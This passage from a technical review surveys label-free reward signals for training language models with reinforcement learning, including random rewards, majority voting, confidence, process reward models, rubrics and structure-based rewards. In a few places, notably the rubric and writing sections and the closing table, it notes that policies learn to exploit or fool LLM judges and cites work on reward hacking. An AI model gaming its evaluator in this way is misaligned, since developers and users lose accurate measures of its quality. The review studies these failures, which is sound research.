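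Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But unlike MATH-500, their new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, where a better choice of strategy may help much less. A fairer test would use new problems of the same kind as MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes closer, and random rewards did little there, but it is much harder than MATH-500.

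*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers have found contamination only in test sets, and that its own training problems come from sources not listed in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This does not answer the objection, which is about the test problems. The training set may not be clean either, since it includes AMC and AIME problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many problems from those contests. The paper's more useful finding is that clipping under random rewards makes the policy's output less varied, but that reducing variety is not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

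*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors the contamination explanation and proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open and lists a third explanation, in which strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards and the clipping bias is too small to matter.

There is now good evidence that the effect is not limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a checkpoint of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but replaced the problem with random tokens and rewarded the responses at random. The checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 updates. The gain depended on keeping the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the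 ability must have come from pretraining.

The explanations are partly compatible. Clipping could be how a random reward strengthens the base model's existing tendencies, and these could include writing code, using particular answer formats and recalling memorized solutions.

### What the controls add

Training with random rewards shows how much accuracy rises when the reward carries no useful information. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority voting raised accuracy by 27.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, a difference of only 5.7 points. True answers beat random rewards by 7.7 points. Reporting only the 27.1-point gain would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the votes. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison, random rewards added only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the judge.

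The random-reward control has to run as long as the main experiment, because random rewards can take longer to improve a model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, improved only after about 100 updates. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for future work, along with tests on several model families.

Testing a method on a second model family shows whether it depends on one model's pretraining. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently helped the Qwen models but few of the others. Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the outcome probably also depends on the settings.

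The starting score also needs checking. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much better without the official chat template, a set of markers around the prompt that these models had not been trained with. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers and official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

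### Qwen and Llama on three subjects

Rahman, Shen and colleagues studied the role of pretraining more directly in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science, and graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. For each model, they kept only problems it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This selection used true answers, so even the runs with label-free rewards benefited from labels.

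With 1,024 training problems, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved in both mathematics and science. That model's pretraining had included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text.

The team also trained models with true answers to just eight problems. The table shows when the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum and how much accuracy had risen by then. The subject tests are AMC for mathematics, a set of hard science questions, and two kinds of graph puzzle.

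| Model | Training subject | Updates to 99% of maximum reward | Gain on subject test | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 12.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 14.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 6.4 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
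| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 8.3 and 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 10.1 and 1.8 | 9.1 |

Training on eight science problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. A model cannot learn that much mathematics from eight science problems, so nearly all of this gain must come from better formatting, sharpening or remembered answers. The training used ground-truth answers, so label-free rewards are not the only ones that bring out existing ability.

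Llama reached its maximum reward much sooner but improved less on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to Llama memorising the training answers. In another test, they replaced some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. At 50%, Llama got worse in both subjects and Qwen got worse on graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones.

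The researchers found that Llama's solutions were less of what they call faithful than Qwen's, meaning that the written reasoning supported the final answer less often. According to an LLM judge, many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics did not follow from its working. Rewarding such a solution reinforces reasoning that will not help with the next problem. The researchers had also considered whether Llama tried too few approaches, but its solutions were more varied than Qwen's.

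Faithfulness was less informative in other subjects. All the models scored highly on it in science, and Qwen and Llama had similar scores on graph puzzles. A combined measure, the variety among faithful solutions, matched the results in all three subjects. But the team arrived at it after seeing where the simpler measures failed, so it needs testing on other models.

### Repairing Llama before reinforcement learning

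Rahman and colleagues then tried to give Llama the ability it seemed to lack. They took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and continued pretraining one copy on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned versions of both the original and this copy on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with eight labelled problems, with majority voting, or with 70% of the labels wrong.

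Majority voting produced substantial gains only in the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The gains were modest without the extra pretraining and much larger with it. Voting did not work for models that had the extra pretraining but were then fine-tuned on solutions alone, and the standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse. Fine-tuning on traces also made the models' reasoning more faithful.

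This is better evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, because the models share an architecture and differ only in their training. It shows that voting can work outside the Qwen family if the model first gets the right training. That training still relied on labels, since the team kept only traces that reached the correct answer. The traces also contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of text.

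He and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen. A 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning remained stable when rewarded by majority vote, and more than 80% of its rewards were correct throughout. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained the same way, almost none of its rewards were correct by update 200.

### Predicting which models will improve

Developers often choose a base model by running full reinforcement learning on several candidates, which takes a lot of compute. He et al. propose a test that takes less, the Model Collapse Step. They train each candidate with the majority-vote reward and count the updates until fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Models that take more updates to reach this point should gain more from later training with true answers.

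This threshold marks an extreme failure. Wrong answers that lose the vote are correctly given zero reward, so even a problem that every rollout gets wrong yields some correct rewards, unless all the rollouts give the same wrong answer. To fall below 1% overall, a policy's rollouts must agree on a wrong answer to almost every problem.

With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 updates, and the other four after 112, 128, 172 and 195. The models that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with true answers. The number of updates before collapse predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. But the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the early and late groups, so it is weak evidence that collapse timing can rank similar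 models.

Some smaller models also do better on this test than larger ones. In other runs with majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B model based on Llama collapsed about 40 updates later than its 8B version. A later collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more mathematics.

He and colleagues estimate that testing all seven models takes 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training. Both estimates assume eight rollouts of 7,000 tokens per problem:

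$$7{,}000 \times 8 \times 32 \times 662 \approx 1.19\text{ billion}, \qquad 7{,}000 \times 8 \times 17{,}000 \times 7 \approx 6.66\text{ billion}$$

Here 662 is the number of updates before collapse, and 32 is the number of problems per update. The default was 64, which would double the test's token use to about 2.4 billion and reduce the saving from 5.6 times to 2.8 times.

The test saves compute, but it still requires true answers to check which rewards are correct. A few hundred labelled problems would probably be enough, because a fall from most rewards being correct to almost none is easy to detect. Recording when all the rollouts agree would require no labels, but it would not show whether the model had settled on right or wrong answers.

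## How the signals carry over to code, science and open-ended writing

Most experiments so far have trained models on mathematics. A developer with unlabelled problems in another field can either train on mathematics and hope the improvement carries over, or train on those problems directly, with token confidence, a process reward model or an LLM judge as the reward.

Zhao and colleagues' code results and JURY-RL provide some evidence that gains from training on mathematics with label-free rewards carry over to other tasks, but gains from training on true answers generally carried over about as well. The rewards in those runs scored only mathematics, so the results do not show whether a model could learn programming or medicine from such rewards.

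### Confidence as a reward for code

Programming is a good place to test the second option because running the code gives a reliable comparison. Agarwal and colleagues had already matched the results of test-based rewards on code by using an entropy reward and early stopping. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained for longer in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* Their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is small and already writes long chains of reasoning. They trained it on 6,753 competition problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

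The policy trained with real tests as the reward scored 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 updates. Policies trained with each of the four confidence rewards reached about that score early and then declined.

| Reward | Peak score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6, after 30 updates | 13.9, after 160 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1, after 50 | 13.9, after 170 |
| Top-two gap | 15.0, after 40 | 13.3, after 150 |
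| Self-certainty | 15.2, after 50 | 9.3, after 200 |

Token entropy's peak score is 1.2 points above the score with real tests, but this version of LiveCodeBench has only 279 problems, so the difference could be due to chance. A developer would also need tests to know when the score had peaked.

By update 100, the average solution had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the policy trained on tests still averaged about 5,300. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent, as connecting words did in *No Free Lunch*. Cutting the uncertain passages that contain such words raises the average confidence per token, which probably explains the shorter solutions. Some longer runs failed in the opposite way, producing outputs that nearly filled the 8,192-token limit. In both cases, the policy grew more confident in correct and incorrect programs alike,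 so its confidence predicted correctness less well than before.

Jin and colleagues also tried training on confidence as a warm-up before training with real tests. After 50 updates on self-certainty, 40 updates with tests brought the policy to 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from tests alone, so a short warm-up may reduce the testing needed. After 105 updates on self-certainty, 40 updates with tests brought it to only 12.0%.

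Results on other models are mixed. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores after training with test-based rewards, the best of the four confidence rewards, or random rewards.

| Model | Tests | Best confidence reward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, longer outputs allowed | 18.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |

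On the smallest model, random rewards did slightly better than any confidence reward, and they also did better on AIME. On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty beat real tests by almost seven points and kept its lead through the end of the run at update 105, but the two were level on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems. Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence works once a model is large enough, but the 7B model did worse than the 4B one. Qwen3-4B was by far the best of the three at programming, so its confidence may have been a better guide to correctness.

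### Why programs are hard to vote on

Jin and colleagues left out majority voting because it needs answers that a program can compare. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same answer, such as 204, but correct programs rarely match character by character. To add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one program might use a loop and another the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and a vote on the text would count them as different answers.

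A developer could run the programs and vote on their outputs, but the result would depend on which inputs were chosen. The loop and the formula agree for every positive $n$, but for $n = -3$ a typical loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. Someone has to decide whether that input matters, which is part of writing tests. Comparing outputs is even harder for larger software projects, because running the code requires a copy of the environment around it.

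So far, step-level rewards for code have mainly supplemented tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the program is correct, so a policy cannot earn that reward with convincing reasoning and a broken program.

### Step scorers in other subjects

A PRM trained on mathematics helps much less in other subjects. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. The table shows how many points this weighting added to a plain majority vote.

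| Subject | Plain vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd's PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

With at most 150 questions per subject, the small differences mean little, but the benefit clearly fades as the subject moves away from calculation.

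Zeng and colleagues then trained a PRM, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it improved on plain voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Both the variety of subjects and the question format mattered. A version trained on a random mix of subjects beat one trained on the same amount of mathematics, even on mathematics questions.

VersaPRM's step labels came from a larger Llama model that was given the correct answer to each question. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it judged sound and 70% of those it judged faulty. After they removed the correct answer and the detailed definitions of a good step from its instructions, agreement on the sound solutions fell to 7%. A newer model would probably do better, but a developer in a field without answer keys could not use this method and expect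 equally accurate labels.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether step scores are useful outside mathematics. They trained scorers for steps and for whole solutions, each in a version that outputs only a number and a version that writes an analysis first. In mathematics, the number-only step scorer beat the number-only whole-solution scorer, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, these two were about equal. The step scorer that wrote an analysis did poorly, and the whole-solution scorer that wrote one was the most reliable of the four.

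Step labels outside mathematics are noisy because language models supply most of them, and a step scorer's errors build up as solutions get longer. Suppose a scorer judges each sound step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will approve every step of a sound ten-step solution 60% of the time, but of a sound 40-step solution only 13% of the time. A scorer that stops at the first error also rejects solutions that correct the error later.

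Filtering the training data made this worse for the scorer that writes an analysis of each step. Lee and colleagues kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels, and a long solution offers more chances for a mismatch. This left the step scorer with 94,156 analyses, skewed towards short solutions, and the whole-solution scorer with 171,780. The best scorer in this comparison is in effect an LLM judge fine-tuned on known answers. Judging the whole solution is therefore the safer default in fields outside mathematics.

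### What counts as a step

In a mathematical solution, each line should follow from the ones before it, so a reader can usually find the first line that is wrong. Errors in other fields often can't be traced to a single line. A doctor who never asks about allergies may write a series of correct statements and still prescribe a dangerous drug. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of step scorers for medicine, notes that mathematics-based tests do not cover missed safety checks, skipped prerequisites or too narrow a list of possible diagnoses.

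A step can also need more than one kind of check. When a model searches documents as it reasons, a step may be logically valid but unsupported by the passage it cites, and *PRO-Step* (2026) trains its scorer to assess both logic and support. *LegalReasoner* (2025) scores each step of a court judgment for correctness, progress towards a verdict and potential, then takes the lowest of the three, so a true but irrelevant remark gets a low score.

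In a multi-turn medical consultation, a step may be a question to the patient or an order for a test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final action can reinforce a procedure that happened to work once but would fail if the case changed. These steps are hard to compare across rollouts, which soon lead to different situations. *FaithMed* (2026) therefore groups steps taken with similar evidence in view and compares scores only within each group.

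### Step scores as a reward in medicine

Most of these scorers only choose among finished answers, but *MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MAPLE follows TTRL but weights each vote by the solution's lowest step score from Med-PRM, a medical PRM that checks steps against clinical guidelines and medical literature. Each of the four tests is multiple-choice or asks for a diagnosis from a list.

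| Training and choice of final answer | MedQA | MedMCQA | DDXPlus | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain vote | 68.3 | 60.0 | 74.0 | 83.3 |
| Untrained, PRM picks | 71.4 | 63.0 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| TTRL | 69.8 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 85.7 |
| MAPLE, plain vote | 68.3 | 63.0 | 78.0 | 90.5 |
| MAPLE, PRM picks | 73.0 | 66.0 | 83.0 | 85.2 |

Fan and colleagues report that MAPLE consistently beats TTRL, but that result depends on letting the PRM pick the final answer on some tests and using a vote on another. When a plain vote is used on every test, MAPLE scores higher than TTRL on three and lower on MedQA. A fairer measure of what training adds is the comparison where the PRM picks the answer for both MAPLE and the untrained model, which shows a gain of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Many of the scores on two of the tests are whole percentages, so the samples may have been as small as 100 questions,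 in which case a three-point gain would amount to three questions.

The choice of PRM mattered too. With another medical scorer, MedS³, in place of Med-PRM and a plain vote at the end, the policy did worse than TTRL on three of the four tests. Specialist training doesn't guarantee a good scorer either. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared four step scorers for training models to reason about medical images, and GPT-5-mini, a general model, was the best. Med-PRM takes only text as input, so it could not be used to check whether a step described the image correctly.

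### Rubrics in medicine and science

Rubrics don't require dividing work into steps, because a criterion can apply to the whole response, including what it leaves out. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, usually with a reference answer in view, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. The best version gave GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10.

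Training with rubrics written for each prompt gave better results than using a judge that scored without a rubric. The relative gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics.

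To find out how much the rubric's author matters, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the judge saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8 |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Having a rubric at all made the largest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, and those written by Qwen-7B, a model no larger than the policy, led to 31.9. For rubrics written by o3-mini, adding a reference answer raised the score by about four points. The table does not show that models write better rubrics than physicians, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9 in one set of runs and 37.2 in another.

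GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench results, so a policy that learned to exploit its biases would have scored well on both. The physicians' criteria limit this problem but do not remove it. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

Later work combines rubrics with other checks and examines how they fail. One experiment in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* used known answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and the mixture beat either alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses medical and science rubrics that also list faults. If $g_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ applies and 0 when it does not, the reward is

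$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

If two desired qualities are worth 5 and 3 and one fault is worth −2, a response that has only the first quality and avoids the fault scores 0.7. An empty response scores 0.2 because it also avoids the fault. The study compares candidate judges with the majority verdict of a reference panel, but experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that agreement with such a panel poorly predicts how well a judge works in training.

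### Why confidence favours trivial text

For writing, a developer might want to avoid LLM judges because good ones are expensive and people disagree about quality. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried average log-probability as the reward and found that it pushed the policy towards stock phrases.

Their explanation considers one token at a time. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it samples words at those rates, the average log-probability is −1.03. If it always writes the first word, the average rises to −0.69. Without constraints, a policy therefore maximizes this average by always writing the most likely word. The most likely answer to a mathematics problem is often correct, but the most likely sentence in a story is usually a cliché.

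Their correction, TCER, compares two versions of the same model: a general one, $\pi_b$, and a specialist, $\pi_s$, fine-tuned on good writing. The reward for each token $y$ is

$$r(y) = \log \pi_s(y) + k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_b(y)}.$$

The last factor is large for words that the specialist uses more than the general model does. The weight in front of it is close to zero for words that were already nearly certain. The table shows the calculation for three words with $k = \lambda = 1$, values chosen for illustration.

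| Word | Specialist | General model | Log-probability | TCER reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Unusual, typical of good writing | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| Unusual, no more typical | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The predictable word still scores highest, so at these settings the correction makes originality cheaper but does not reward it outright.

Across nine writing scores, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 63.2 at the start and 72.3 after fine-tuning on good writing. Reinforcement learning with plain log-probability as the reward raised the average to 74.2, and TCER raised it to 75.9. TCER's largest advantage over plain log-probability was 3.2 points, in literature and the arts. Without the weight that limits TCER's correction on near-certain words, the average fell to 72.3, the same as after fine-tuning, so the correction helped only when the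 weight was included.

Fine-tuning on thousands of samples of good writing produced most of the improvement. The method also adds a reference text to each group of rollouts, though leaving it out lowered the score by less than a point. TCER therefore needs no judge during training, but it still needs examples of good work, because without them there would be no specialist to compare with.

### Confidence from a different model

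*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) keeps the log-probability reward but computes it with a frozen model from another family, here called the verifier. To raise its reward, the policy has to write text to which the verifier assigns high probability, so becoming more confident in its own output is no longer enough.

One study trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions, mostly with a 4B-class Gemma model as the verifier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared responses to 805 prompts. Each trained model beat the version it started from, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%, where 50% is a tie. The lowest win rates came from models that already followed instructions well. With 805 prompts, the standard error is up to 1.8 points, so the 52.5% win rate might not reflect a real improvement.

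Using the verifier's confidence worked better than using the policy's own. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the win rate was 71.4% with the Gemma verifier and 58.0% with RENT, the token-entropy reward. With the instruction-tuned version, the win rates were closer, at 52.5% and 51.7%. A verifier with random weights still gave a win rate of 55.8%, so some of the gain does not come from the verifier's knowledge.

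On OLMo, Gorbett and Shirazi's method, which uses no preference labels, had a 44.0% win rate against the DPO model. That is a modest but clear loss, although they also describe the method as matching DPO.

The method does not escape the bias towards trivial text. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_\phi$ the verifier, the average reward for a whole response, before any adjustment for length, is

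$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\phi(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi) - H(\pi_\theta).$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the verifier, which helps if the verifier's writing is better than the policy's. The second rewards low entropy, so the best response in the long run is the one to which the verifier assigns the highest probability. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see the policy collapse onto such responses, but they did not test long runs.

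### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, leave both probability and correctness out of the reward and look at how a solution is organised. A small separate model turns each step of the reasoning into a vector, and software groups similar steps, so that all the calculations might form one group and all the checks another. Two groups are linked if a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

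$$\tfrac12\,C + \frac{1}{1+L},$$

where $C$ measures how often a group's neighbours are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups.

A solution that passes through four groups in a straight line has $C = 0$ and $L = 1.67$, for a reward of 0.375. A solution that plans, calculates, checks and returns to planning links three groups in a triangle, so $C = 1$, $L = 1$ and the reward is 1, even if the answer is wrong. The reward is based on earlier findings that this kind of structure is more common in successful reasoning.

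Training with the structure reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%, and training with true answers raised it to 71.7%. Before training, its solutions to AIME 2025 averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the training limit of 8,192. If the tests used the same limit, part of both gains may come from finishing more solutions within it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 2.0 points with the structure reward and 4.6 with true answers.

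Another test used 3,294 open-ended prompts with no right answers. On WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 29.9 to 40.3. EMPO, which rewards low entropy, lowered the score slightly. GPT-4o gave these scores, and the team later had two newer models grade the same outputs. The table shows the change from the untrained model under each judge.

| Training | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
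|---|---|---|---|
| SARL with PPO | +10.4 | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| SARL with GRPO | +9.1 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
| EMPO | −0.7 | −0.1 | −7.1 |
| DPO with preference labels | +0.4 | −0.2 | −8.0 |

The judges use their scales differently, so the score differences are not strictly comparable across judges, but all three rate the SARL policies higher than the untrained one. The ranking is less certain on AlpacaEval, where EMPO scores 27.6% and SARL with GRPO 27.0% after adjustment for length. Each of these comparisons is based on a single training run.

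### When another judge keeps the score

Language models judged nearly all of these writing and conversation results. TCER, Cross-Model Entropy and SARL do not train on a judge's grades, which makes direct hacking of the judge less likely. Still, a reward that makes text more predictable to one language model may also make it more pleasing to another, and human readers might not agree. Changing the judge, as in *SARL*, reveals preferences specific to one model but not those that most language models share. Mathematics offers a partial check because answers are graded against a key. There, TCER beat plain log-probability by 1.3 points on a Qwen model and 1.7 on a Llama model, similar to its advantage in writing.

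In the table, "untested" means that none of these experiments used the signal to train a policy in that field.

| Signal | Code | Science, medicine and law | Open-ended writing and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence | Works in short runs; fails in long ones on most models | Fails in science, where Rahman and colleagues saw collapse | Small gains after fine-tuning on good writing; EMPO fails on WildBench |
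| Majority vote | Untested; programs are hard to compare | Mixed in science and medicine; untested in law | Does not apply, as there is no common answer |
| PRM | Untested without tests | Mixed in medicine; in law, works for choosing answers but untested in training | Untested |
| LLM judge, with or without a rubric | Untested as a replacement for tests | Works in medicine and science, partly on the same judge's scores; untested in law | Works at first; policies often learn to fool the judge |
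| Another model's confidence | Untested | Untested | Works in short runs on small models, by judges' scores |
| Structure of the reasoning | Untested on code alone | Untested | Works by three judges' scores, in single runs |
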